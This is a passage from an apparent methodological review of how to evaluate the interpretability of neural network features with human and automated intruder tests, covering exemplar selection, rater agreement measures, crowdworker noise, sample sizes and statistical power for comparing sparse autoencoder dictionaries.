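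The best features were right about 80% of the time on the original set. Some also worked well on equations with or without an unknown variable, but they did badly on a set of yes/no questions. An earlier layer had good features for some of the other datasets, but the first search had not picked them. Starting the search from the yes/no questions made the results considerably worse. Unlike in the BERT experiment, Heindrich and colleagues chose features with labelled examples, and nobody judged exemplars by eye. Their results still show that a dictionary feature can track a concept in one kind of text but not in another. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) likewise warns that a feature which accurately detects a concept absent from the autoencoder's training data may cover only part of that concept.

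Testers can improve an intruder test by putting random directions through the same procedure, with the same rules for choosing exemplars and intruders. If random directions score 75% and features score 80%, most of the features' score comes from how the network arranges its inputs. Testers can also draw sentences from several collections. In a 2AFC trial, the references could come from Quora and the new sentences from Wikipedia, so that recognizing "questions about songs" doesn't help the rater. The activating and non-activating sentences should both come from Wikipedia, since otherwise the writing style would give away the answer.

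### Duplicates, context and crops

Web pages copy each other, so four strong exemplars may be four copies of the same cookie notice. Raters will find any intruder among them, but the trial contains only one real example. Even without exact copies, the strongest examples can be a narrow group. The Google team found that one Quora question about a rap lyric was among the strongest for 56 of BERT's 768 neurons, and that the 1% of questions furthest from all the others supplied 48% of the top activations. (The neurons' meanings still changed between collections after the team removed these outliers.)

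To avoid near-duplicate exemplars, a tester can allow only one passage per document and drop passages that share most of their words with one already chosen. She should report how many she dropped, because the feature may respond only to the duplicated text. If a feature fires only on copies of one cookie notice, removing the duplicates leaves a single exemplar, and she should describe it as a feature for that notice. Image collections have the same problem with consecutive video frames and resized copies of a photograph.

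Context length, in the sense of how much text the network reads at a time, affects whether a feature fires at all. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that 5% of the features in a 131,000-feature dictionary never fired when the network read 1,024 tokens at a time. On a collection closer to the training data, only 1% never fired, even with 256 tokens at a time, but 15% fired fewer than 200 times. For those features, each decile holds fewer than 20 passages, not enough for five trials with four new exemplars each.

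The amount of text the rater sees also matters. Suppose a feature fires on "she" only when the word refers to a doctor, and the doctor's name and profession appear 60 tokens earlier. In the 32-token passages that Paulo and Belrose used, the exemplars would be four unrelated sentences with "she" highlighted, and raters might well miss an intruder that also had "she" highlighted. Longer passages would show the doctor, but they would also add irrelevant details that could suggest false themes. Running some trials at two lengths would show whether a low score comes from missing context.

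For images, the equivalent choice is how much of the picture to show. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that photographs which activate a unit for feathers will probably show birds, so a rater can't tell whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks, claws or blue sky. The unit would score high in an intruder trial with whole photographs in any of these cases. Cropping to the region that activates the unit removes most of the bird, but too tight a crop may be an unrecognisable patch of brown, as some of Graziani's fragments probably were.

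Researchers who replace raters with language models must also choose which exemplars to show. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) cut each image into a grid, had a model caption every square, and gave the captions to a second model to interpret. They warn that the fineness of the grid strongly affects the quality of the explanations.

Chiaburu and colleagues also had to rank whole images for features that fire on single patches. They ranked by average activation over all patches, which favours images where the feature covers a large area. If each image has 200 patches, one where the feature fires at strength 10 on two patches averages 0.1, while one where it fires at strength 1 on 50 patches averages 0.25. Ranking by the maximum reverses the order. For a feature that responds to eyes, the average would favour crowds and the maximum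 would favour close-ups, so raters could see very different exemplars of the same feature.

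## Human raters: agreement and expertise

A score also depends on who answers the trials. When researchers say that raters agreed about a concept, they may mean that the raters found the intruder, that they gave the same answers, or that the concepts one rater found easy were also easy for the others. High accuracy guarantees some agreement. If two raters each find 90% of the intruders, both are right, and so give the same answer, on at least 80% of the trials. But raters can agree on wrong answers, and they can rank concepts similarly even when one of them is much less accurate.

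### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of trials on which two raters give the same answer. Some answers will match by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the percent agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement to expect if the two raters answered independently but chose each option as often as they really did. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

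α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the share of pairs of answers to the same trial that differ, and *D*ₑ is the share that would differ if answers from all trials were paired at random. Alpha and Cohen's kappa are both 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Kappa needs two raters who answer the same trials, while alpha allows any number of raters and missing answers, which suits crowd studies where each worker sees only some of the trials.

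None of these measures depends on which answer is correct. Suppose two raters answer ten trials with five passages each, and the table shows the number of the passage each rater picked in each trial.

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Rater A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
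| Rater B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The two raters agree on nine trials out of ten. Rater A chose each position twice, so chance agreement, *p*ₑ, is 0.20 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.20)/0.80, or 0.875. Alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.84, or 0.88. This agreement is excellent by the usual conventions, but each rater found only two of the ten intruders, the number expected from guessing.

Raters who do badly but often agree with each other are not guessing, since two people who guess would agree on only about two trials in ten. They are probably reacting to the same misleading item, as when seven of eight raters picked "taxis" from a topic about politics. The tester should read such trials, because the cause may be one stray exemplar or an intruder that belongs to the concept. If raters do badly and also disagree, they probably can't see a theme in the exemplars.

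Kappa also depends on whether the tester records which item each rater picked or only whether the pick was right. Suppose two raters each find 97 of 100 intruders and miss different ones. They pick the same item in 94 trials, and if their answers are spread evenly over five positions, kappa is about 0.93. If the tester records only right or wrong, the raters still match in 94 trials, but the agreement expected by chance rises to 94.2% because nearly every answer is right, and kappa falls to −0.03. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), a study in which people rated chatbot behaviour, notes that alpha can likewise be low despite high percent agreement when most ratings fall in one category.

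The usual verbal labels for agreement don't help much, because papers use different cutoffs. *CTI-HAL* (2025), a dataset of annotated reports on cyberattacks, calls an alpha between 0.6 and 0.8 "substantial" agreement. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024), a paper on explaining image classifiers, counts anything below 0.67 as low. An alpha of 0.65 would be substantial in the first paper and low in the second, so a tester should report the number itself, along with the raters' accuracy.

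To check whether raters rank concepts alike, the tester scores each concept separately for each rater and correlates the scores. The correlation can be perfect even if one rater scores 20 points lower on every concept. It can also be modest when nearly all the answers match, because a few different answers can change the order of concepts with similar scores. In *C2R* (2026), a paper on training sparse autoencoders, three people repeated a language model's task of predicting the activations of 30 features. Their answers matched the model's 97.3% of the time, but the scores correlated at only 0.74.

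### What disagreement can mean

Raters may disagree because the concept is vague, because some of them are careless, or because only some of them know the subject. Individual raters' scores across several concepts often distinguish these cases, but the average score doesn't.

| Feature | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Rater D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 100% | 90% | 100% | 20% | 77.5% |
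| Kinase enzymes | 100% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 42.5% |
| A vague theme | 50% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 42.5% |

Rater D performs at chance even on recipes, so D is probably careless or has misunderstood the task. Rater A always finds the intruder for the enzyme feature, while B and C, who did well on recipes, perform close to chance. A may be a biochemist. On the vague feature, the three attentive raters all do somewhat better than chance, but none does well.

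The last two features have the same average, but the enzyme feature is coherent to someone who knows enzymes, and a tester who relied on the average would wrongly discard it along with the vague one. D's answers should be removed from all three rows because of D's results on the recipe trials, which don't require knowledge of enzymes. Removing B and C for their poor scores on enzymes would be a mistake, because it would leave only the rater who succeeded and make the feature look easy for everyone.

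### Two raters and forty features

Paulo and Belrose each scored the same 40 dictionary features, with three to five trials per feature, and their scores had a correlation of 0.87. A standard 95% confidence interval for 40 features runs from about 0.77 to 0.93. The correlation reflects how similarly they ranked the features. They do not report how often they picked the same passage, or whether one of them was more accurate than the other.

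A correlation of 0.87 is surprisingly high for so few trials. A score based on four trials can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so luck has a large effect. If the features' true scores were spread evenly between 20% and 100%, and two equally able raters each answered a different set of four trials per feature, their scores would correlate at only about 0.53. Each rater would need more than twenty trials per feature for the correlation to reach 0.87.

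The two raters' scores may have correlated because most of the features were either clearly interpretable or clearly not, which a few trials are enough to show. Both raters may also have answered the same trials, so that an easy set of passages raised both scores together. Paulo and Belrose do not say whether the trials were the same. If they were, the correlation shows that two people reacted alike to the same passages, but not that the ranking of features would hold for new passages.

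The raters' background also matters, since both had worked on the test itself. People who expect the same kinds of feature tend to notice and miss the same themes, which raises their agreement without making them more accurate. The two still differed in their scoring, since one LLM judge's scores correlated at 0.86 with one rater's and 0.69 with the other's. Their agreement is reasonable evidence that the scores aren't just one person's taste, but weak evidence about how well people without this background would agree.

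Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, used a similar panel for a different task. Two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders rated written explanations of 40 features, without seeing each other's ratings or the automatic scores. On a pass-or-fail version of the ratings, the automatic score matched one researcher on 38 features and the other on 37, so the two researchers agreed with each other on at least 35. This is encouraging, but the researchers did not have to find a theme themselves, as an intruder rater does.

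### Machine-learning experts and lay people

Fel and colleagues compared larger groups, including people from outside the field, when they evaluated CRAFT, their method for finding concepts in image classifiers. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of image crops that activate it most and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer to get several narrower sub-concepts. The study tested whether these sub-concepts are more coherent than the original concept.

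The participants were 36 experts and 37 lay people, all unpaid volunteers. The experts were researchers, developers or engineers working in machine learning, and the team recruited them through an announcement in its own laboratory and company. Each participant completed 30 intruder trials with five image crops each, 15 on concepts and 15 on sub-concepts. In 15 separate binary-choice trials, they saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts and chose which of the two groups it fitted better.

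| Result | Experts | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder found, concepts | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Intruder found, sub-concepts | 74.8% | 67.0% |
| Sub-concept preferred in the binary choice | 76.1% | 75.0% |

Both groups did better on sub-concepts than on concepts, but the improvement was statistically significant only for lay people (*p* = 0.043, against 0.18 for experts). The gap between the groups was larger, about nine points on concepts and eight on sub-concepts, but Fel and colleagues did not test it. The gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance if all 2,190 answers were independent, but they came from only 73 people, and answers from the same person tend to be alike.

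Most of CRAFT's published examples come from familiar classes such as chainsaws, parachutes and golf balls, so knowledge of the objects probably doesn't explain why the experts did better. They may have been used to small crops and to the textures and object parts that image networks pick out. They may also have tried harder, since some presumably knew the researchers. Either explanation could apply to Paulo and Belrose's own trials, so lay people would likely score below 64% on the same features.

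The binary choice has no right answer, because the crop belongs to both groups. It measures preference, and the experts' and lay people's preferences were almost identical. (The paper reports odds of 3.53 for the experts, but a share of 76.1% gives odds of about 3.2.) This similarity is weak evidence that raters agree on individual crops. Two people who each picked the sub-concept three-quarters of the time, independently of each other, would still match on 62.5% of trials. The preference for sub-concepts is clear, but a narrower group of pictures will usually look more alike, so a crop taken from it should often seem to fit better.

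### Specialist subjects

Expertise in neural networks is different from expertise in a concept's subject matter. Networks trained on scientific papers, legal documents or protein structures are likely to have concepts that only specialists recognise. Giving the same trials to specialists and lay people would test this directly, but neither Fel and colleagues nor Jedryszek and Crook did so. Jedryszek and Crook used only an LLM judge for their proteins.

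Sun and colleagues' results give some indirect evidence that raters' expertise matters. They recruited raters through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. For three of the four methods compared, raters had the most trouble with concepts from a task about the purpose of citations in scientific papers. With ProtoTEx, they found only 35% of the intruders, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Of the 42 participants, 16 had a graduate degree or doctorate, but many of the others may have had little practice in reading scientific prose.

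One of ProtoTEx's results supports this explanation. By an automatic measure, 45% of its citation concepts had a clear meaning, as high as in any of its other tasks, so the raters may have missed themes that were there. But only 60% of ECO-Concept's citation concepts had a clear meaning by the same measure, its joint lowest figure, and those concepts may themselves have been worse. Sun and colleagues did not compare raters who knew the field with raters who did not, so the cause remains open.

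Raters can also disagree about finer distinctions within a familiar subject. Graziani and colleagues found that participants accepted each other's labels less often for dog breeds than for other classes, because they disagreed about which animal a fragment showed. Experts don't always agree either. In *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept*, experts judging explanations reached moderate agreement on sparrows but considerably less on blackbirds.

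Mixing specialists with lay people can make agreement worse. *Investigating Correlations of Inter-coder Agreement and Machine Annotation Performance* (2019) compared experts and non-experts who labelled concepts in 1,200 images from historical video. The experts were more consistent than the non-experts, but agreement on concepts was lower in the combined group than in either group alone. This was also true, by a small margin, for the individual concepts "military parade" and "theatre performance". Each group apparently used the labels in its own way. A tester with a mixed panel should therefore report each group's scores separately, and choose the group according to the claim. A claim that biologists can recognise a feature has to be tested on biologists, and a failure by lay people doesn't count against it.

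### Crowdworkers

Specialists are scarce and expensive, so testers with many concepts usually turn to crowdworkers and must guard against careless answers. In a separate study of how well explanations help people predict a classifier's output, Fel and colleagues recruited experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 5,000 completed jobs and an approval rate above 98%. They removed anyone who failed a practice session or a quiz on the instructions. Each test included a catch trial, a question that anyone paying attention should get right. Workers earned $1.40 for five to eight minutes, or $10.50 to $16.80 an hour. Sun and colleagues paid $10.50 an hour and used a screening test.

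Pay matters because a worker on a low piece rate earns more by answering quickly. Screening matters too, but the tester should base it on catch trials that are easy for everybody, such as an intruder trial with four photographs of bananas and one of a bus. Removing workers who did badly on the concepts under test will raise the score whether or not the concepts are coherent.

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured how often crowd workers make mistakes when judging whether an image shows a given concept. They picked five neurons with clear descriptions, such as "lizard", from an image classifier and had nine workers label each of 300 images. About 13% of the answers differed from the dataset's own labels. The figure would probably be higher for vaguer concepts.

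When a concept is rare, an error rate of 13% means that most of the images a worker marks will be wrong. If 10 of 1,000 images show a lizard, a worker will correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 of the other 990. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes the more common crowd test, in which workers see only images that activate the neuron strongly and say whether the description fits. Oikarinen and colleagues wanted labels for images across the whole range of activations, where most images do not show the concept, so they needed a better way to combine noisy answers.

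They compared the average of the workers' answers, a majority vote, and a method based on Bayes' rule. If *a* of *m* workers say yes, each worker is wrong with probability η, and a share β of images show the concept, the probability that this image shows it is

β(1 − η)ᵃ ηᵐ⁻ᵃ / [β(1 − η)ᵃ ηᵐ⁻ᵃ + (1 − β)ηᵃ(1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵃ]

With η = 0.13 and β = 0.01, three workers give the following results.

| Workers who say yes | Average | Majority vote | Bayes' rule |
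|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.002 |

If two of three raters say an image shows a lizard, majority voting accepts that label. Bayes' rule, starting from a 1% chance of a lizard, gives only a 6% chance that the label is right, because lizards are rare and mistakes are common. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried replacing the fixed 1% with an estimate for each image from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. If SigLIP put the chance at 50%, the same votes would raise it to 87%. They report that the Bayesian method reached the same accuracy with about a fifth as many ratings.

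The formula assumes that workers make mistakes randomly and independently. That is reasonable for careless mistakes, but not for a misunderstanding that many people share. If all nine workers took a salamander for a lizard, the formula would put the probability that they were right above 99.99%, even though their answers reflect a single shared mistake. It would also overestimate the probability that the two raters who kept picking the same wrong passage were right. Adding raters helps with careless mistakes, but correcting a shared misunderstanding takes someone with the relevant knowledge.

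In an intruder trial, the tester already knows the right answer, so she does not need to combine votes to find it. Taking the majority answer would in fact change the question to whether a group can find the intruder, and usually raise the score. But careless answers still lower the score. If coin-flipping caused all the errors in Oikarinen and colleagues' yes-or-no task, 26% of the answers were careless. With the same carelessness in trials of five items, a concept that attentive raters get right 95% of the time would score

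0.74 × 0.95 + 0.26 × 0.20 = 0.755

or 75.5%. Trials on hand-labelled concepts, like those in the study of ACE, would show how far carelessness had lowered a group's scores.

Attentive raters also learn as they work. In a study by Fel and colleagues, some participants had to predict a classifier's answers for pictures of leaves without any explanations. They saw only five training images before each of three tests, but their accuracy rose from 70.1% to 76.8% and then 78.6%. Intruder raters can learn a concept's theme in the same way. Paulo and Belrose mixed the order of their features to limit this, but could not avoid it entirely because they ran repeated trials on each feature. A crowd study can show each worker each concept only once, so that every trial tests whether the worker can discover the theme.

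Workers also get used to the format, so concepts that come late in a session have an advantage unless the order differs between workers. The intruder's position within a trial can matter too. Jedryszek and Crook's LLM judge found 28% of the intruders that came first in the list and 40% of those that came last. People may also find intruders more easily in some positions, and if one method's intruders appeared there more often than another's, its concepts could look more coherent for that reason alone. Placing the intruder in each position equally often for every concept removes this problem with no downside.

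## How many trials, concepts and raters are needed

Scores depend partly on chance, even when raters are careful and trials are well built. Adding trials makes the score for a single feature more precise. Estimating the average for a whole dictionary precisely requires more features, and showing that a result holds for people in general requires more raters.

### Scoring one feature

Suppose a rater guesses on five trials about a feature, each with five items. The probability of exactly *k* right answers in *n* trials is C(*n*, *k*) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* trials are right. The probability of exactly three right answers is 10 × 0.008 × 0.64, or 5.1%, and the probability of three or more is 5.8%. So if no feature in a dictionary had a theme, about one in seventeen would still score 60% or more.

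Under a common rule, a feature passes if guessing would match or beat its score less than 5% of the time. The table shows what this rule requires and how often a feature with a faint theme and a true score of 40% would pass.

| Trials | Right answers needed | Chance that guessing passes | Chance that a true 40% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.7% | 9% |
| 10 | 5 | 3.3% | 37% |
| 20 | 8 | 3.2% | 58% |
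| 50 | 16 | 3.1% | 90% |

Five trials can pick out a very clear theme but will miss most faint ones. A failure after five trials is therefore weak evidence that a feature has no theme.

The standard error of a score, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), measures how far it typically falls from the true value *p*. With a true score of 64% and ten trials it is 15 points, so one set of ten trials could easily give 50% and the next 80%. A confidence interval turns this into a range of plausible true scores. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples:

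(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p̂* is the observed score, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Six right answers out of ten, a score of 60%, give a Wilson interval from 31% to 83%. The same score gives 46% to 72% with 50 trials, and 55% to 65% with 400. When all ten answers are right, the simple standard error is zero, which wrongly implies that the score has no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%.

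### Testing many features

A rule that guessing passes 5% of the time produces many false passes when a researcher applies it to many features. Jedryszek and Crook tested 141 features of their protein model. If the judge had guessed on every trial, about seven features would have passed at the 5% level. (The true number would have been nearer four. A typical feature had 42 trials and needed 14 right answers, which guessing reaches only 3% of the time.)

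Even if seven of the 61 features that passed were false passes, the judge must have found some pattern in most of the others. The pattern could be weak, though, since 14 out of 42 is only 33%.

Two standard corrections make the rule stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of one or more false passes below 5%. With 141 features, each test has to meet a level of 0.035%, so a feature with 42 trials needs 19 right answers, or 45%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It sorts the features by the probability of scoring at least as well by guessing, from lowest to highest, and passes all features up to the last one whose probability is below 0.05 × *i*/141, where *i* is its place in the list. On average, at most 5% of the features that pass are then false passes. This suits a first screening, where a few mistakes do little harm.

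Jedryszek and Crook relied instead on a 50% threshold they had fixed in advance, which 17 features reached. Guessing would reach it at most one time in a thousand, even for the features with only 24 trials.

Features with true scores near the 50% pass mark are the most likely to be misclassified. With 42 trials, a feature with a true score of 45% would pass about three times in ten, and one with a true score of 55% would fail about two times in ten. One feature scored 42% and failed, although a separate check against protein annotations linked it to sites that bind zinc. Reporting every score with its interval avoids making 49% and 51% look like different kinds of result.

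### Comparing two dictionaries

Researchers often want to know whether a new kind of autoencoder yields more coherent features than an old one. If the true averages are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent trials needed per dictionary is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives it 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Telling 60% from 65% takes about 1,470 trials per dictionary, while telling 60% from 80% takes about 80.

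Independence between trials is important because the researcher learns a lot about one feature from ten trials on it, but much less about the other 32,000. If that feature is very clear, all ten answers will probably be right.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike trials on the same feature are. For right-or-wrong answers, it is the variance of the features' true scores divided by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average true score. If true scores are spread evenly between 20% and 100%, their variance is 0.053, and ρ is 0.053/0.24, or 0.22. If half the features score 20% and the other half 100%, ρ is 0.67. If all features have the same true score, ρ is zero.

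Features clearly differ in their true scores. In Paulo and Belrose's human trials, a third of features scored above 80% and one in seven scored below 30%. If every feature had had a true score of 64% and ten trials, only about 8% would have scored above 80% and fewer than 1% below 30%. A ρ of 0.3 is a reasonable assumption for planning.

A study with *m* trials per feature needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many trials as one whose trials are all independent. This factor is called the design effect. With ten trials per feature and ρ = 0.3, it is 3.7, so the study needs about 5,400 trials instead of 1,470. The table shows other ways to reach the same power.

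| Trials per feature | Features per dictionary | Trials per dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,470 | 1,470 |
| 5 | 650 | 3,230 |
| 10 | 540 | 5,440 |
| 50 | 460 | 23,100 |

Going from 10 to 50 trials per feature quadruples the total number of trials but reduces the number of features needed by only 80. No number of trials would bring the requirement below about 440 features (1,470 × 0.3), because the estimate still depends on which features are sampled. Running one trial on each of many features takes the fewest trials to estimate a dictionary's average, but you learn almost nothing about any single feature. At 20 seconds a trial, 5,440 trials would take people about 30 hours per dictionary. An LLM judge makes this affordable, as Jedryszek and Crook paid $28.76 for 5,640 trials.

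### Raters are a sample too

Answers from the same rater are also alike. If raters' true averages vary with a standard deviation of 7 points, these differences alone give the average of two raters an error of about 5 points, however many trials each rater answers. Ten raters reduce the error to about 2 points, and fifty to 1 point. Having every rater judge features from both dictionaries removes part of this error from the comparison, because a rater who is generally good at the task raises both scores.

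A mixed-effects model handles both kinds of similarity at once. For rater *i* and feature *j*, it can take the form

log(π/(1 − π)) = β₀ + β₁*D* + *u*ⱼ + *v*ᵢ

where π is the probability of a right answer and *D* is 1 for the new dictionary and 0 for the old one. The term *u*ⱼ makes some features easier than others, and *v*ᵢ makes some raters better than others. The model assumes that each set of terms follows a bell curve and estimates its width from the data. The researcher is interested in β₁, the difference between the dictionaries. For an average rater and an average feature, a rise from 60% to 65% corresponds to a β₁ of 0.21.

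This form allows π to fall to zero, although guessing among five items is correct 20% of the time. It is better to set π to 0.2 + 0.8*L* and let the right-hand side of the equation determine *L*.

A simpler method is to average each feature's trials into one score and then bootstrap the features, which means repeatedly drawing a new set of features from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the result. Jedryszek and Crook used this method and found that testing only features that reappear when the autoencoder is retrained cut the number of tests per coherent feature by a factor of 4.4, with an interval of 2.2 to 8.5. The interval is wide despite the 5,640 trials because they covered only 141 features, of which 17 passed.

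### What published comparisons could have detected

Paulo and Belrose's human average of 64% comes from 105 features. With 15 trials per feature and ρ = 0.3, its standard error is just under 3 points, and its 95% interval runs from about 59% to 69%. If two dictionaries were each tested in a study of this size, the true difference between them would have to be about 11 points to be detected with 80% power. These figures don't account for differences between raters, and the study had only two.

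Sun and colleagues collected 60 answers per method and task, but these covered only 20 concepts. With ρ = 0.3, a comparison of this size needs a gap of about 30 points, such as 50% against 80%. Their method beat the next best by 12 points on beer reviews and 13 on news, so neither result is convincing alone. But it came first on all seven tasks, which would have a chance of about one in 16,000 if the four methods were equally good and the tasks independent.

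Two 2024 papers from largely the same research group used blinded ratings to check whether a new kind of autoencoder made features harder to interpret. The classic autoencoder's sparsity penalty makes it underestimate how strongly features are active. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) addressed this by having one part of the network decide which features are active and another estimate their strength. Five raters judged 150 features from the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B, without knowing which kind of autoencoder each feature came from.

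If each kind supplied half the features, and each feature counted once as a pass or a fail, each study could have reliably detected a difference of about 20 percentage points, and the two together about 15. A finer rating scale would have helped somewhat. Rajamanoharan and colleagues rightly wrote that they could not determine conclusively whether either kind was better. The abstract's phrase "similarly interpretable" is a little too strong for a study of this size, since the new features could have been 10 points better or worse.

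The second paper, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), introduced a simpler design, the JumpReLU autoencoder, which sets each entry to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. The paper compares it with Gated autoencoders and with TopK ones, which keep only the largest entries. It reports that randomly chosen features of all three kinds were similarly interpretable in manual and automated studies.

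To show that two dictionaries are equally good, a researcher has to choose a margin too small to matter and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference in scores lies within it. For a margin of 5 percentage points either way, with scores near 60% and no real difference, this takes about 1,640 independent features per dictionary for 80% power.

Random samples also reveal little about rare kinds of feature. JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders tended to have more features that fire on over 10% of all tokens than Gated ones, and those in JumpReLU autoencoders tended to be less interpretable. These features made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of about 131,000, so a random sample of 100 features would have at most a 6% chance of including one. Yet if there were 78 of them, just under the 0.06% limit, they would supply about eight or more of the features active on an average token.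 Evaluating them requires sampling them separately.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) has a smaller sample but reports its uncertainty clearly. Its autoencoders save storage by letting each dictionary direction use only some of the layer's 512 neurons. Two LLM judges rated the coherence of 25 features per autoencoder from 1 to 5, without knowing which autoencoder each came from.

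| Neurons per direction | Average coherence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 3.59 | 3.21 to 3.96 |
| 200 | 3.72 | 3.34 to 4.06 |
| 7 | 2.83 | 2.43 to 3.27 |

Mendoza-Smith correctly calls the first two "statistically indistinguishable", but the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.75 points or more. The drop to 2.83 is 0.76 points, the only difference large enough to detect. Detecting a difference of 0.25 would take roughly 230 features per autoencoder.

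Each judge rated each feature three times, which makes 150 ratings per autoencoder. Treating these as 150 separate features would give a standard error of roughly 0.08 instead of 0.19, and intervals less than half as wide. The published intervals are as wide as expected from 25 features.

### Noise in automated scores

Automated scoring can cover far more features than human raters can, but its scores also vary from run to run. Chanin measured this variation for SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders. One of these tests is related to the intruder test because it scores descriptions of features. A language model describes 1,000 randomly chosen features, a second model uses the descriptions to predict which new examples activate each feature, and the score is the share of correct predictions.

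Chanin ran the test five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. The average score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. To decide how far apart two autoencoders must be when each has been scored once, he used the formula

|Δ|\* = *t* × *s* × √2

where *s* is the standard deviation and *t* is 2.78, a larger multiplier than the usual 1.96 because *s* itself comes from only five runs. The result is about 3.93*s*, or 0.016. A gap between 0.839 and 0.845 could therefore be noise.

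Part of the noise comes from which features the test samples. When Chanin kept the same 1,000 features in every run, the standard deviation fell from 0.004 to 0.002, but on three other autoencoders the reduction was smaller or absent. A separate experiment with 200 features had a standard deviation of 0.010, which by the same rule requires a gap of about 0.04.

Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. Chanin puts it at about 1.6*s* with three runs per autoencoder and 1.0*s* with five, but his formula gives 2.3*s* and 1.5*s*. With five runs, two autoencoders would need to differ by about 0.006 on the description test.

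These thresholds apply to two autoencoders. A claim that one training method is better than another needs several autoencoders trained with each method, since two training runs of the same method also give different results. Chanin trained four variants of one design, three times each, and measured them repeatedly during training. Differences between the variants explained only 16% of the variation in the description score, below the 20% he set as the cutoff for a score that can reliably tell the variants apart. Another 11% came from differences between training runs of the same variant, and 72% from changes within a run, some of which were real improvement. The three sets of runs did not agree on the best variant, so a researcher who had trained each variant only once could have picked a different winner.

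### Floors and ceilings

A test has a floor effect when many concepts score near the lowest possible value and a ceiling effect when many score near the highest, and both hide differences between concepts. In a five-item intruder test, the floor is 20%, and a feature with four unrelated exemplars scores the same as one whose theme is too subtle for the raters to notice.

Ceiling effects also increase the number of trials needed to compare methods. Suppose raters miss half as many intruders with one method's concepts as with another's. If the miss rates are 40% and 20%, detecting the difference takes about 80 independent trials per method. If the intruders are so easy to spot that the rates are 3% and 1.5%, it takes about 1,530. Ghorbani and colleagues' test, in which participants missed only 1% of the intruders, had this problem.

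The realistic minimum score can be higher than chance. In Chanin's experiment with 200 features, an autoencoder with random weights, adjusted to have about as many active features as a trained one, scored 0.694 on descriptions. The trained autoencoder scored 0.790. A difference of 0.016 between two autoencoders is therefore about a sixth of the gap between random and trained, even though it is small on a scale from 0 to 1.

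A small pilot shows whether a test is too easy or too hard. If most concepts score above 95%, the tester needs harder intruders. If most score near 20%, she needs easier intruders, or exemplars with stronger activations, to find out whether the concepts have any theme. She should make these changes before the main study and discard the pilot scores, since adjusting the test until a favoured method does well would bias the result.

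### Choosing features before seeing scores

The researcher also has to choose the features before she knows how they score. Suppose 1,000 features all have a true score of 40%, and each gets five trials. About ten will score 100% by luck. If she publishes those ten as examples of what the method finds, readers will see perfect scores, but new trials on the same ten would give about 40%.

The best protection against biased results is to draw features at random from the whole dictionary, fix the number of trials per feature in advance, and report every feature tested. A researcher who samples rare and frequent features separately should do so in the same way for each dictionary, as Mendoza-Smith did. It is reasonable to remove features that never fire or that fire almost everywhere, but the report should state how many were removed.

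Jedryszek and Crook disclose that they changed their plan after seeing results. They first compared the features most and least likely to reappear after retraining and found no difference in coherence. This was because they had matched the two groups on how often they fire, which limited both to features that fire often, and hardly any of these were clearly interpretable. A broader sample then showed a correlation, and they focused the main study on less frequent features, where a separate test suggested the effect would be strongest. The effect they report there may well be real, but it is probably larger than a random sample of the dictionary would show.

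The same caution applies to a simpler screening signal they tried, the share of a feature's activations that fall on its most common amino acid. It did better than reappearance after retraining, but they thought of using it after noticing that it correlated with the judge's accuracy on these same 141 features. They call the comparison exploratory and recommend testing the signal on new features.

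## Replacing human raters with metrics and language models

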